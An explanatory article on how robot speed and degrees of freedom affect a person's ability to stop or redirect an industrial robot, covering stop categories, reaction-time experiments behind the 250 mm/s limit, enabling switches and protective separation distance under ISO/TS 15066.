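# Robot speed, freedom of movement and the human ability to stop or redirect a robot in a shared workspace

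## What does it take to stop or redirect a moving robot?

Industrial robots are programmable machines, most often jointed arms, that lift, weld, paint, assemble and pack. Many work behind fences, but others work within reach of people, and wheeled carriers and humanoids may share aisles with staff. In these shared spaces, safety depends on whether a person or device can stop or redirect the robot before it hits someone. The robot's speed and the number of ways it can move both affect whether this is possible.

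A worker might be sorting parts one metre from a robot arm that has spent all morning carrying boxes from a conveyor to a pallet on its far side. If the arm then swings toward the worker, it is not necessarily broken. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a guide that the US workplace safety regulator wrote for its inspectors, lists some ordinary causes: one program may call another that runs at a different speed or to a different position, and a long program may contain movements so rare that nobody nearby expects them.

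### Available time and intervention time

To prevent the collision, someone has to notice that the movement is wrong, decide what to do, and act, usually by reaching for and pressing a button. The signal then has to reach the robot's controller, and the brakes or motors have to stop the moving mass. The intervention time is the total time from the start of the dangerous movement until the robot stops, including any time the worker spends looking away before noticing the movement.

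The available time is the time before the robot arrives, roughly the gap divided by the closing speed. The basic condition for preventing harm is then:

intervention time < available time, where available time ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

When a robot and a worker are one metre apart, a closing speed of 0.25 m/s leaves four seconds before contact, 1 m/s leaves one second, and 2 m/s leaves half a second. OSHA gives 0.25 m/s as the limit for a robot arm in manual mode, when a programmer may be standing within its reach.

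*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a timing budget for a small work cell at Siemens, based partly on data sheets and settings and partly on measurement. A humanoid robot carried cubes between two stations, and a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects when something interrupts it, guarded the open side. The electronics took 65 to 120 milliseconds in total: 11 ms for the curtain to detect an intrusion, 4 to 10 ms to read the input, 15 to 40 ms for the safety controller's program cycle, 30 to 39 ms for the wireless message, and 5 to 20 ms for reception on the robot. The mechanical stop took another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, so better electronics would have saved little time.

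If a person with a button replaces the light curtain, the same figures put the quickest stop at about 0.35 seconds after the press and the slowest at 1.1 seconds. The person has the rest of the available time to notice, decide and press.

| Closing speed | Available time over one metre | Left for the person, quickest stop | Left for the person, slowest stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 4 s | 3.65 s | 2.9 s |
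| 1 m/s | 1 s | 0.65 s | none |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.15 s | none |

These remainders are rough and can be too low or too high. They can be too low because a braking robot slows down, so it covers less ground than the simple division implies. If it brakes evenly from 1 m/s over a full second, it travels half a metre, and the worker in the "none" row would have about 0.4 seconds. Meeting the condition is therefore enough to prevent contact, but a robot that narrowly misses it may still stop in time. The remainders can be too high because the table uses the same stopping times at every speed, although a faster robot generally needs longer to brake. The stopping times also come from a humanoid that has to keep its balance, and an arm on a fixed base will have different ones.

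Closing speed counts the movement of both the robot and the person, so it can be high even when the robot is slow. Ding and colleagues note that the standard for placing protective sensors assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. If a robot moves at 0.4 m/s toward someone approaching at that pace, the gap closes at 2 m/s.

### Degrees of freedom, autonomy and shared workspaces

A real robot may approach from many directions, rather than along the single line assumed so far. These directions depend on its degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which it can move. Each joint of an arm normally counts as one, and a wheeled base adds driving and turning. The Unimate, an early industrial arm that the American engineer George Devol described in a patent filed in 1954, had six, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article from ANSI, the US standards institute. A robot needs at least six to put its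 hand at any point and at any angle, because a position in space takes three numbers and an orientation takes three more. According to OSHA, the number of axes influences the volume a robot can reach, which extends well beyond its base.

A robot with many joints can still be predictable. A six-joint arm that repeats one program on identical parts will follow the same path all day, and people nearby can learn where it goes. Its movements become harder to predict when the workpiece or the surroundings vary, or when a program selects the movements as it runs.

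Autonomy here means only that the robot works without somebody continuously operating it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027, similarly defines autonomous mobile machinery as having an autonomous mode in which all the essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. This complicates the steps above, because when a wrong movement begins, the only person watching may be the one in the robot's way, who may have a box in both hands and no button within reach.

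A shared workspace is any space that a person and a powered robot can both occupy. Whether a workspace is shared depends more on the job than on the machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the international standard for makers of industrial robots, avoids the popular term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. The same light arm might hand over foam packaging in one plant and sharp blades in another. A fenced cell also becomes a shared workspace whenever a programmer or repairer has to go inside with the power on, as OSHA notes some jobs require.

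### Stopping and redirecting

A person can try to prevent the collision by stopping the robot or redirecting it. A stop command is simple because the person only needs to know that the robot should not continue, not where it is heading. To redirect the robot, the person has to choose a new path, be sure that it is clear, and convey the choice correctly. OSHA describes a common mistake in which a worker commands an arm to move left and it moves right from the worker's point of view, because the arm hangs overhead or faces another way. When there is only half a second to act, such an error could be worse than doing nothing.

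The EU Machinery Regulation limits the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine to starting it, stopping it, or moving it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor may do these things only while able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly.

Stopping and redirecting can overlap. A press that has closed on someone's hand may need to reopen, because halting it would leave the hand trapped. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard for emergency stops, does not cover how to design such reversals but allows them as part of an emergency stop.

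### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person triggers an emergency stop with a single action, typically by pushing a red button. ISO requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override the machine's other functions. In a protective stop, the safety controller halts the robot automatically when a device such as a light curtain or laser scanner detects a person.

Safety engineers treat the red emergency stop button as a supplement to other safeguards, though newcomers often take it for the main one. ISO (2015) describes the emergency stop as complementary to other protective measures, and Ding and colleagues likewise rely first on the light curtain and the layout of the cell. The button is secondary because it takes longer to work. A person has to notice the danger, decide to act and press the button, whereas a protective stop replaces these steps with a sensor that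 responds in about a hundredth of a second.

A light curtain detects that something has crossed a line, not that a robot is doing the wrong thing. The worker in the opening scene was already standing a metre from the arm, so a curtain at the edge of the area would not trigger. Only a sensor that covers the space around the arm, or one that detects contact, could help. A person with a stop button can in principle react to a fault that no designer foresaw, if they are quick enough.

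An older device falls between the two. Programmers who work close to an arm hold a three-position switch, which lets the robot move only while they keep it half pressed. A startled person tends either to let go or to clench, and either reaction stops the robot, so the programmer doesn't have to reach for a button and has little to decide. The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, explains that the 2025 standard makes the switch compulsory. But the switch protects only while somebody is holding it, so a passer-by without one can't rely on it to stop the robot.

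### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

A robot can stop in several ways, whatever triggers the stop. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies them by what happens to the robot's power.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. Ding and colleagues describe a Siemens reference design in which pressing the emergency button opens two contactors (electrically operated switches), which disconnects the motors. The advantage is that no program has to keep working afterwards. But a robot can keep moving after it loses power, and a walking robot falls over. A drive without power coasts until it comes to rest, according to *Definitions*, a help page from the motor drive maker Schneider Electric. On an arm with brakes in its joints, each joint brakes as fast as it can, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that the arm may leave its programmed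 path.

A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the robot is still, then cuts it. The emergency button on a Universal Robots arm triggers this kind of stop. The motors bring the arm to a controlled stop along its programmed path, so if that path leads toward a worker, the arm keeps moving toward them as it slows.

In a category 2 stop, the robot halts but the power stays on. Universal Robots uses it when a person interrupts a light curtain. The arm holds its position under monitoring and can resume once the person has left. The monitoring matters because the motors could in theory start moving again. *Stop Category*, a manual page from the robot maker Rainbow Robotics, describes a version in which any change of position during the hold triggers a category 0 stop.

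The stop categories involve a tradeoff between controlling the robot's path and depending on its controller. Their numbers don't rank them by speed or safety. Universal Robots reserves category 0 for faults and exceeded limits, which makes sense because a controller that may be faulty shouldn't be relied on to steer the robot as it brakes.

### Wiener's warning

The concern that a machine may act before its operator can respond is older than nearly all of this equipment. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in a lecture in December 1959 and published it in *Science* the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses machines whose operation may be "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" in time.

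Wiener argued in the passage that if we use a machine that we cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. His conclusion concerns the choice of purpose, and he did not ask for slower machines or better brakes. People often cite the passage as a general warning that fast machines escape control, which is broader than his conditional claim.

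Wiener's argument depends largely on the word "data". He wrote that human action is feedback action, meaning that people correct what they do by observing its results. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand for lack of information about where the limbs are. A working stop button is of little use to someone who learns too late that they need to press it. Of the steps above, Wiener placed the problem mainly in noticing and deciding, although his example of a driver who hits a wall before managing to stop the car involves all of them.

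Wiener's "fast" did not refer to physical speed either. One of his examples is a bottle factory whose owner goes bankrupt because production should have ended six months earlier. His main technical case is a program that learned to beat its own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He offered no measurements and was not writing about robot arms beside workers, but the mismatch he described between two time scales applies there too.

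A protective stop partly addresses Wiener's concern, because its sensor receives data within milliseconds. But an engineer must decide in advance which events should trigger the stop, so human judgement is still needed before the machine starts, which is when Wiener thought it had to be sound.

### Two claims about robots

The claim that speed reduces the chance to intervene is partly arithmetic, since doubling the closing speed halves the time available from a given distance. This calculation does not show whether people can react quickly enough at the speeds robots actually use, how much longer a faster robot takes to brake, or how far automatic stops make up for the lost time.

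The other claim is that freedom of movement also reduces the chance to intervene, though not by making the robot arrive sooner. An extra joint adds to the movements the robot could make next, so a person may need longer to recognise a wrong one, and sensors must cover a larger region. A legged robot's freedom of movement can also rule out the simplest way to stop it, which is cutting the power. This claim is less certain than the first, because the joints that let an arm reach a worker can also let it bend out of the way.

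## How quickly can a person notice a wrong movement and press stop?

Most measurements of how fast people stop a robot that moves wrongly date from the 1980s and mainly concern programmers. To teach a robot a task, a programmer stands beside the arm and drives it from point to point with a hand-held control box called a teach pendant. In *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, Helander and Karwan (1987) studied a welding plant where the operator did this 25 to 50 cm from the nozzle at the end of the arm. A fence cannot protect someone that close, so safety depends on the arm moving slowly and the operator reacting quickly.

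### Where the 250 mm/s limit came from

In 1986 the Robotic Industries Association, a US trade body, published a national standard that capped the slow speed of any part of a robot at 25 cm (10 inches) per second. ISO proposed the same figure, measured at the flange where the tool attaches, and OSHA (1987) repeated it in its guidelines. Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing company, used 15 cm/s, based on industry experience and foreign recommendations, and the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association recommended 14 cm/s. In an early alert, NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, advised reduced speeds "consistent with adequate worker response" but gave no number.

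In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987), Helander, Karwan and Etherton called the 25 cm/s limit "clearly arbitrary". As far as they could tell, only the Japanese figure came from an experiment on people. Helander and Karwan add that members of one of the association's own committees and of the US group advising ISO also recognised this.

The 25 cm/s limit is arbitrary, but there are two different defences of it. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, presents it as a speed at which people could recognise a hazard and react to it. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, argues that at this speed there is generally only a risk of being bumped, which would make it less important whether the person reacts in time. But a slow arm can still kill someone who has no room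 to step back. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast*, Etherton's follow-up study, describes the danger as fatal crushing between the robot and a fixed object.

### Reduced speed in the 2025 standard

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by standards committee member Matthias Umbreit, lists reduced speed as a mandatory safety function in ISO 10218-2:2025, the part of the standard that covers finished robot installations. The limit is still 250 mm/s. On 7 September 2026 the EU published references to both parts of the standard in its Official Journal, so a manufacturer who follows the standard can presume that a machine meets the legal requirements it covers.

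The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has stricter rules for checking the speed. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, a safety specialist at the controls maker KEBA explains that a safety function must monitor the speed of Class II robots in manual reduced-speed mode. Class II includes all industrial robots except very weak ones.

Where on the robot the limit applies also matters. DGUV measures the speed at the tool holder, whereas a user in the Universal Robots forum discussion *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode* quotes the 2025 text as referring to "accessible moving parts". The two speeds can differ a lot. If a tool sticks out half a metre from a wrist turning at 60 degrees per second, the tip moves at about 0.5 m/s while the holder barely moves.

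The same user asked whether the limit now applies to every robot that shares space with people. Another replied that the standard only defines "reduced speed", and that designers may use a higher speed if their risk assessment supports it. A third reported running unguarded applications at 650 to 700 mm/s after measuring collision forces, though under the earlier edition of the standard. These are practitioners' opinions, not ISO rulings, but they are consistent with the rest of the standard, which according to ANSI also provides for a manual high-speed mode. DGUV describes that mode as a way to test a program at operating speed. So people work near robots that move faster than 250 mm/s, and the reaction-time experiments are relevant to them too.

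### A model of the reaction

Helander and colleagues divided the human part of the intervention time into three steps:

T = Tp + Td + Tm

Tp is the time to perceive the movement and recognise it as possibly dangerous, Td the time to decide whether to press stop, and Tm the time to move the hand to the button. Etherton's version adds the time the controller and brakes take. The available time is d/v, where d is distance and v is speed. Helander and colleagues mistakenly printed this as v/d, which would give people more time to escape a faster robot. Helander and Karwan made the same error but wrote d/v near the end of their report.

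In this model, a person can fail by responding too late or by wrongly deciding that the movement is safe, and the total risk is the sum of the two probabilities. A fast average reaction is therefore not enough, because the average excludes cases where the operator never presses the button.

**Perception.** Helander and Karwan proposed that perception time falls as the movement becomes easier to see:

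Tp = Ip + Kp × e^−(λ − δ)

Here λ measures how easily a person can pick out the movement, and δ is the lowest value at which they have a reasonable chance of noticing it. For someone with their back to the robot, λ is below δ. Ip is the shortest possible perception time, perhaps 50 ms, and Ip + Kp is the longest, perhaps 300 ms. The value of λ depends on the arm's speed, size and contrast with the background, and on how much attention the operator's main task takes. Helander and colleagues expected the main task to be the hardest of these to model.

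**Decision.** For this step they used signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from background noise. Some safe movements look odd and some dangerous ones look normal, so the operator needs a threshold for how suspicious a movement has to look before they press stop. Pressing for a dangerous movement is a hit, and failing to press is a miss. Pressing for a safe movement is a false alarm, which stops the line for nothing. The best threshold is:

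β = ((1 − p) / p) × g

where p is the share of movements that are dangerous and g is the cost of a needless stop divided by the cost of a miss. The operator should press when what they see is at least β times likelier to come from a dangerous movement than from a safe one. A separate quantity, d′, measures how different the two kinds of movement look.

The formula implies that people will miss a larger share of dangerous movements when such movements are rare. The table uses an illustrative d′ of 3, which means that the two kinds of movement look fairly distinct.

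| Dangerous movements | Cost of a miss compared with a needless stop | Dangerous movements caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 25 | equal | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | equal | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 times as high | 77% |

The first row resembles a laboratory experiment, and the second resembles a factory where stopping the line seems as bad as missing a fault. In the third row, the operator treats a miss as much worse and catches most of the faults, but also makes about 12 needless stops per thousand movements. Nobody really thinks a stoppage is as bad as an injury, but Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can push an operator's threshold too high. Management can change the threshold through instructions and feedback, whereas d′ only improves with things like better lighting or more skill. Real operators also adjust their thresholds less than is optimal under the formula,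 so the actual differences between the rows would be smaller.

Signal detection theory predicts which choice a person makes but not how long the choice takes, so Helander and Karwan treated decision time as a constant that varies from person to person.

**Hand movement.** Fitts' law relates the time of an aimed movement to its distance and the size of the target:

Tm = Im × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and Im is a constant of about 70 to 120 ms. The hand would take 0.22 to 0.37 seconds to reach a 2.5 cm button 20 cm away. At 60 cm, it would take 0.32 to 0.55 seconds.

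Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured the hand movement separately. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 rested three fingers on a touch pad while they watched a robot work. When it made an erratic movement, they let go of the pad and pressed a stop button on the same pendant. The hand movement took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average, depending on the button's size and position. Buttons on the front of the pendant were the quickest to reach, apparently because the hand did not have to change direction.

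Collins also found that a half-inch button took only 2 to 17 ms longer to press than a one-inch button. Fitts' law in the form above predicts a difference of at least 40 ms when the hand starts more than a couple of centimetres away. The model therefore seems to overstate the effect of button size, at least for practised users of a pendant. It also applies only when the button is within reach. At the welding plant, operators cleaned the welding tip about 30 times a day from a position where they could not reach the emergency stop.

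### How far the arm travels before someone presses stop

The Japanese limit of 14 cm/s came from a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, which both reports from Helander's group describe. The subjects were seven male students, three women and one person described only as "aged". Each pressed a pendant button that should have made the robot rise, but it moved toward them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. On average, they took 0.53 seconds to stop it.

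A limit based on the average time would not protect people who react more slowly, so the Japanese guidance added two standard deviations to the average, which gave 1.42 seconds. It also assumed that a programmer's face might be 20 to 30 cm from the robot. To travel no more than 20 cm in 1.42 seconds, the arm can move at 14 cm/s at most. At 25 cm/s, it would travel about 36 cm in that time and hit even a programmer whose face was 30 cm away.

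The standard deviation of the reaction times is about 0.45 seconds, nearly as large as the mean. The times can't have followed a normal distribution, since that would put about 12% of them below zero. Most people probably reacted quickly and a few took much longer. With so few subjects, 1.42 seconds is only a rough estimate of how long the slowest people take.

Helander and colleagues then ran a pilot experiment to see how reaction time changes with speed. Nine men aged 20 to 60 watched an arm move to a target and back in a straight line, 20 to 30 times per trial. On three of these movements, chosen at random, the arm moved past the target, and the subject had to hit a large button.

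| Arm speed | Mean reaction time | Mean overrun distance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | about 400 ms | 6 cm |
| 25 cm/s | about 310 ms | about 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | about 250 ms | 10.9 cm |

They also tested 35 cm/s, and found that the overrun distance grew in a straight line with speed.

When the arm's speed tripled from 15 to 45 cm/s, people's reaction time fell from 400 to 250 ms, but the overrun distance still rose by about 80%. This distance is roughly the speed multiplied by the reaction time, so keeping it constant would have required a reaction time of about 133 ms, which is less than people normally need to see something and press a button.

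A straight line through the published averages shows why:

overrun distance ≈ 3.5 cm + (0.16 s × speed)

This may mean that the arm had to go about 3.5 cm too far before anyone could tell that something was wrong, and that the response then took another 0.16 seconds at any speed. A faster arm would cover the 3.5 cm sooner, so people would notice the error sooner, but the arm would also go further during the 0.16 seconds. Helander and colleagues did not offer this reading, and three averages are not enough to prove it. Another possibility is that the subjects could see an overrun coming before the arm reached the target, because an arm due to stop normally slows down first. That would also explain why 0.16 seconds is so short.

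The next table compares how far a robot would travel at higher speeds under these different reaction times, before any braking.

| Speed | Pilot experiment's line | Sugimoto's mean, 0.53 s | Sugimoto's slow reaction, 1.42 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.07 m | 0.20 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.08 m | 0.13 m | 0.36 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.53 m | 1.4 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.36 m | 1.1 m | 2.8 m |

The speeds in the last two rows are well above those in the pilot experiment, so these rows indicate the scale of the problem and are not predictions. The 1.42-second column probably overstates the distances at 1 and 2 m/s, because people would notice such fast movements sooner. The pilot column applies to someone who is watching the arm and expecting it to go wrong. With that reaction time, a worker one metre from an arm moving at 1 m/s could stop it with plenty of room to spare, but with the reaction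 time in the last column, the arm would hit them.

### Distraction, poor light and misplaced confidence

*Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) argues that the real problem may be whether technicians notice an unexpected movement at all, because programming a robot takes so much of their attention. In a follow-up experiment, Etherton therefore recorded how often people failed to respond as well as how far the arm travelled. The experiment tested nine male volunteers aged 20 to 30 and varied the arm's speed, its contrast with the background and the consequences of a wrong decision.

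In a doctoral thesis, *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion*, Beauchamp (1989) tested more of these conditions with five students and four industrial workers. The robot arm travelled further before they stopped it when it moved faster, when their own task was more complex, or when the movement began at the edge of their vision. It also travelled further at 10 lux, which is very dim for a workplace, but increasing the light beyond 100 lux did not reduce the distance. The results suggested that dim light and low contrast impair performance more at higher speeds.

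Beauchamp used these results to build a statistical model of overrun distance. Like the Japanese guidance, Beauchamp assumed that nobody puts their face closer than 20 to 30 cm to a robot, and recommended a maximum speed of 17 cm/s. The recommendation covers only robots without a dead-man switch, which stops the robot when the operator lets go. Beauchamp's figure is close to the Japanese one and both are well below 25 cm/s, but both depend on the assumption about the face. If the face is 50 cm away, the far end of the range at the welding plant, even a 1.42-second reaction would be quick enough for an arm moving at 25 cm/s.

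People may also stand closer to a slow robot because it looks harmless. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment in which Mitsuo Nagamachi asked people to stand as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. At 46 cm/s the median distance was 19.5 cm, which the arm would cover in 0.42 seconds. At 14 cm/s it was 1.3 cm, or less than a tenth of a second away. People therefore left themselves less time with the slower robot, so a speed limit may lose some of its benefit if workers respond by standing closer. Helander and Karwan doubted how far the results applied to real work, since the subjects were students in a university laboratory with little reason to be careful.

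In another of Nagamachi's experiments, the robot dropped a part beneath its arm and paused. The subjects judged it completely safe to reach in during a pause of three or four seconds, however fast the arm moved. Nagamachi thought this would be unsafe in real life. A pause is hard to interpret because a robot may stop for several reasons, including a fault, an operator's command or a program waiting for some condition, and only some of these mean it will stay still.

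### How far to trust the old experiments

All of these experiments were small. In *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications*, Beauchamp and Stobbe (1995) found only 11 studies of human performance around robots.

The more serious weakness is that the subjects expected faults. In the pilot experiment, between 10% and 15% of the movements were faulty, and every subject had practised with two faults beforehand. Collins told subjects that the robot was newly installed and prone to malfunctions, let them practise 20 stops, and placed them behind a plywood barrier. A programmer who has watched the same arm work correctly for months will probably react more slowly, or not at all. Helander and Karwan wrote that a proper test would need long sessions with very few faults, because frequent faults would stop being unexpected. The measured times are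 therefore best treated as close to the fastest people can manage.

Some recent experiments use larger samples, but they measure how people feel about robots rather than how quickly people stop them. In *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (2025), Haney, Ammons and Choi had 56 people move objects around a table in virtual reality while a simulated arm did the same opposite them. Its joints turned at 60, 120 or 180 degrees per second. Even at the slowest of these speeds, a base joint turning an outstretched 85 cm arm would move the tip at about 0.9 m/s, well above the old limit.

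Average surprise rose from 1.19 to 1.65 on a six-point scale as the arm sped up, and fear rose by about as much. Both ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale and fell as the trials went on, while trust in the robot rose. Growing used to a robot is reasonable when it works properly, but it could also make people slower to suspect a fault. Haney and colleagues did not test this, since nobody had to stop the arm.

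NIOSH has since studied mobile robots. *Perceived Safety During Human-Robot Interaction with an Autonomous Mobile Robot* (2026) found that the robot's speed and path had the largest effects in a simulated loading task. It too covered perceived safety, workload, trust, distance-keeping and task performance, but not how long people take to stop a robot.

### What an enabling device removes

A programmer can react faster with the three-position switch on a teach pendant (an enabling device) because they only have to let go or clench to stop the robot. An ordinary dead-man switch has only two positions, so a frightened person who clenches their hand would keep the robot running. ISO (2025) refers to a separate electrical standard for three-position switches.

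The device mainly saves the time it takes to move a hand to the stop button. Based on Collins's measurements, the saving is 0.11 to 0.17 seconds, or about 3 to 4 cm of robot travel at 0.25 m/s and 11 to 17 cm at 1 m/s. It could be larger, because Collins's subjects had a button on the pendant they were already holding, and an operator may have to reach for one on a control panel. When the programmer is suddenly frightened, the device can also remove the need to decide to stop, and it works if the programmer falls or drops the pendant.

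According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 standard requires an enabling function under certain conditions, and this function triggers a protective stop. By default it has to meet performance level d, a stricter grade of reliability than the level c for an emergency stop. This makes sense because someone working within reach of the arm depends more on the enabling switch than on the emergency stop button.

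But the enabling switch does not help anyone notice a dangerous movement. A programmer who is looking at a workpiece will keep the switch half pressed while the arm drifts toward their head. Helander and colleagues write that the subjects in Sugimoto's experiment pushed a stop button, whereas Helander and Karwan write that they released a button they were already holding. If the second account is right, the average reaction time of 0.53 seconds does not include reaching for a separate button, and is close to what a person would achieve with an enabling switch. In that time, an arm being tested at 1 m/s would still travel about half a metre before the programmer released the switch.

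## How much distance does an automatic stop need as robots get faster?

A sensor can stop a robot sooner than a person with a button or an enabling switch, because it only has to detect that somebody is too close, while the person has to notice a wrong movement. But the sensor also stops many movements that would have done no harm.

A light curtain detects people only at a fixed line. Speed and separation monitoring covers the space around the robot. Sensors track the distance between person and robot, and the robot slows or stops before the gap becomes too small. The designer has to work out the minimum distance, which depends on how fast the person and the robot can move and how quickly the robot can stop.

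### The protective distance

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification on collaborative robots that ISO published in 2016, calls the smallest safe gap the protective separation distance. If a person comes closer than this while the robot is moving, the robot has to stop. The formula is:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is the distance the person covers before the robot is at rest, including both the system's reaction time and the braking time.
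- Sr is the distance the robot covers during the reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- Ss is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is how far a part of the body can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it.
- Zd is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the possible error in the robot's own position.

The person's speed comes from another standard, ISO 13855, which covers how far a safeguard must be from the hazard. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. If using 2 m/s gives a distance of more than half a metre, the designer may recalculate with 1.6 m/s but must still use at least half a metre.

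C depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, Ding and colleagues use C = 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects 30 mm objects needs an extra 12.8 cm, because a hand can get partly through before it blocks enough light to be detected. A laser scanner that sweeps at knee height cannot detect an outstretched arm, so C has to cover the length of the arm.

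### How the distance grows with speed

Suppose a person walks toward an arm at 1.6 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm brakes at a constant 3.33 m/s². An arm moving at 1 m/s takes 0.3 seconds to brake, so the person walks for 0.4 seconds and covers 0.64 m. The arm covers 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.15 m while braking, so the three distances add up to 0.89 m. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds, still without the margins C, Zd and Zr.

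| Robot speed | Person's movement (Sh) | Robot before braking (Sr) | Robot while braking (Ss) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.04 m | 0.49 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.89 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 1.92 m |
| 4 m/s | 2.08 m | 0.40 m | 2.40 m | 4.88 m |

With v as the robot's speed in metres per second, the sum is:

Sh + Sr + Ss ≈ 0.16 + 0.58v + 0.15v²

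The 0.16 m is the distance the person walks during the reaction time, which is the same at any robot speed. The middle term grows in proportion to the robot's speed. Most of it is the distance the person walks while the robot brakes, since a faster robot takes longer to brake. Only the robot's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, because a robot that is twice as fast takes twice as long to stop and has twice the average speed while stopping.

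Doubling the speed from 1 to 2 m/s therefore multiplies the distance by about 2.2, less than the factor of 4 that the squared term alone would give. The squared term becomes the largest only at about 3.9 m/s. At ordinary speeds, most of the protective distance allows for people who keep walking while the robot stops.

Floor area grows with the square of the distance. A circle with a radius of 0.89 m covers about 2.5 m², and one with a radius of 1.92 m covers about 11.6 m². In a crowded factory, the larger circle is much more likely to have somebody in it.

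### Payload, arm extension and stronger braking

A robot's braking rate varies with its operating conditions. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*, an appendix to a robot manual, gives separate graphs for each model. Epson tests one joint at a time, stopping it from about one third, two thirds and 100% of its maximum speed. It repeats the tests with different loads and arm extensions, and publishes the results for the extension at which the robot takes longest to stop.

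Simple mechanics explains why load and extension matter. Suppose that nearly all the moving mass m is at the tip of an arm of length r, and that a joint brakes with a fixed torque τ. The tip then slows at a rate of τ ÷ (m × r), so doubling either the load or the extension halves the braking rate. Extension also has another effect, because a longer arm has a faster tip when the joint turns at the same speed. The tip's braking distance is:

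Ss = ω² × m × r³ ÷ (2τ)

where ω is the joint's turning speed. Doubling the load doubles this distance, but doubling the extension multiplies it by eight. A real arm has mass along its whole length and has to brake against gravity too, so the actual factors will differ.

The next table shows what happens to the worked example if braking is half or twice as strong.

| Braking rate | Distance at 1 m/s | Distance at 2 m/s |
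|---|---|---|
| 1.67 m/s² | 1.52 m | 3.48 m |
| 3.33 m/s² | 0.89 m | 1.92 m |
| 6.67 m/s² | 0.58 m | 1.14 m |

Stronger braking shortens the distance that both the robot and the person travel while the robot is slowing down. But even a robot that could stop instantly once it began braking would need 0.36 m at 2 m/s, because the robot and the person would keep moving during the reaction time. Braking strength is also limited, because too abrupt a stop could overload the robot's joints or throw off its load.

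### The NIST tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped draft the section of ISO/TS 15066 on speed and separation monitoring, and built a system to test the proposed equation. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a seven-axis robot hanging from an overhead rail. Two laser scanners, about 0.4 m above the floor, tracked anything that moved nearby.

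To find the robot's braking rate, the team ran it past a fast light sensor at different speeds and recorded where it stopped. The sensor's delay was negligible, so the part of the stopping distance proportional to speed gave the robot's reaction time, 0.113 seconds, and the part proportional to speed squared gave its deceleration, 5 m/s². The robot stopped 0.22 m further on at 1 m/s than at a crawl, and 0.63 m further on at 2 m/s. Doubling the speed thus nearly tripled the distance, as expected from this reaction time and deceleration.

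The scanners, tracking software and network links were slower, and the team allowed 0.41 seconds for the whole system to react. The team had not tried to speed up the data flow, and wrote that such delays would be unacceptable in a real application. With a person moving at 2 m/s and a robot at 0.5 m/s, the required distance was 2.15 m. The robot's movement accounted for only 0.23 m of this, and the person's for 1.02 m. The remaining 0.9 m was a margin for the person's size and uncertain position.

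In August and September 2011, the team pushed a mannequin on a rolling platform toward the robot while it ran back and forth over about two metres. The robot passed if it stopped before the centres of its gripper and the mannequin came within 1.15 m of each other. It passed at 0.5 and 1 m/s but failed at 2 m/s. The limit included a margin, so the two did not necessarily touch when the robot failed.

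Szabo and colleagues suggest that errors in the mannequin's measured position could explain the failure. Their printed equations suggest two other possible causes. The test required a separation of 0.9 m around the person plus 0.25 m around the robot, but the calculation of when to stop included only the 0.9 m. The equation for the trials at varying speeds also kept the 2.5 cm braking distance for 0.5 m/s, although the robot needed 40 cm at 2 m/s. If the software used the equation as printed, the robot would have begun to stop too late.

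The tests also exposed problems with the proposed rule. It ignored the direction people were moving, so the robot stayed still while somebody walked away and restarted only when they were far enough off. It also let the robot stop but not slow down. The team experimented with slowing, which reduces the distance the robot needs and shows the worker that the tracking system has detected them.

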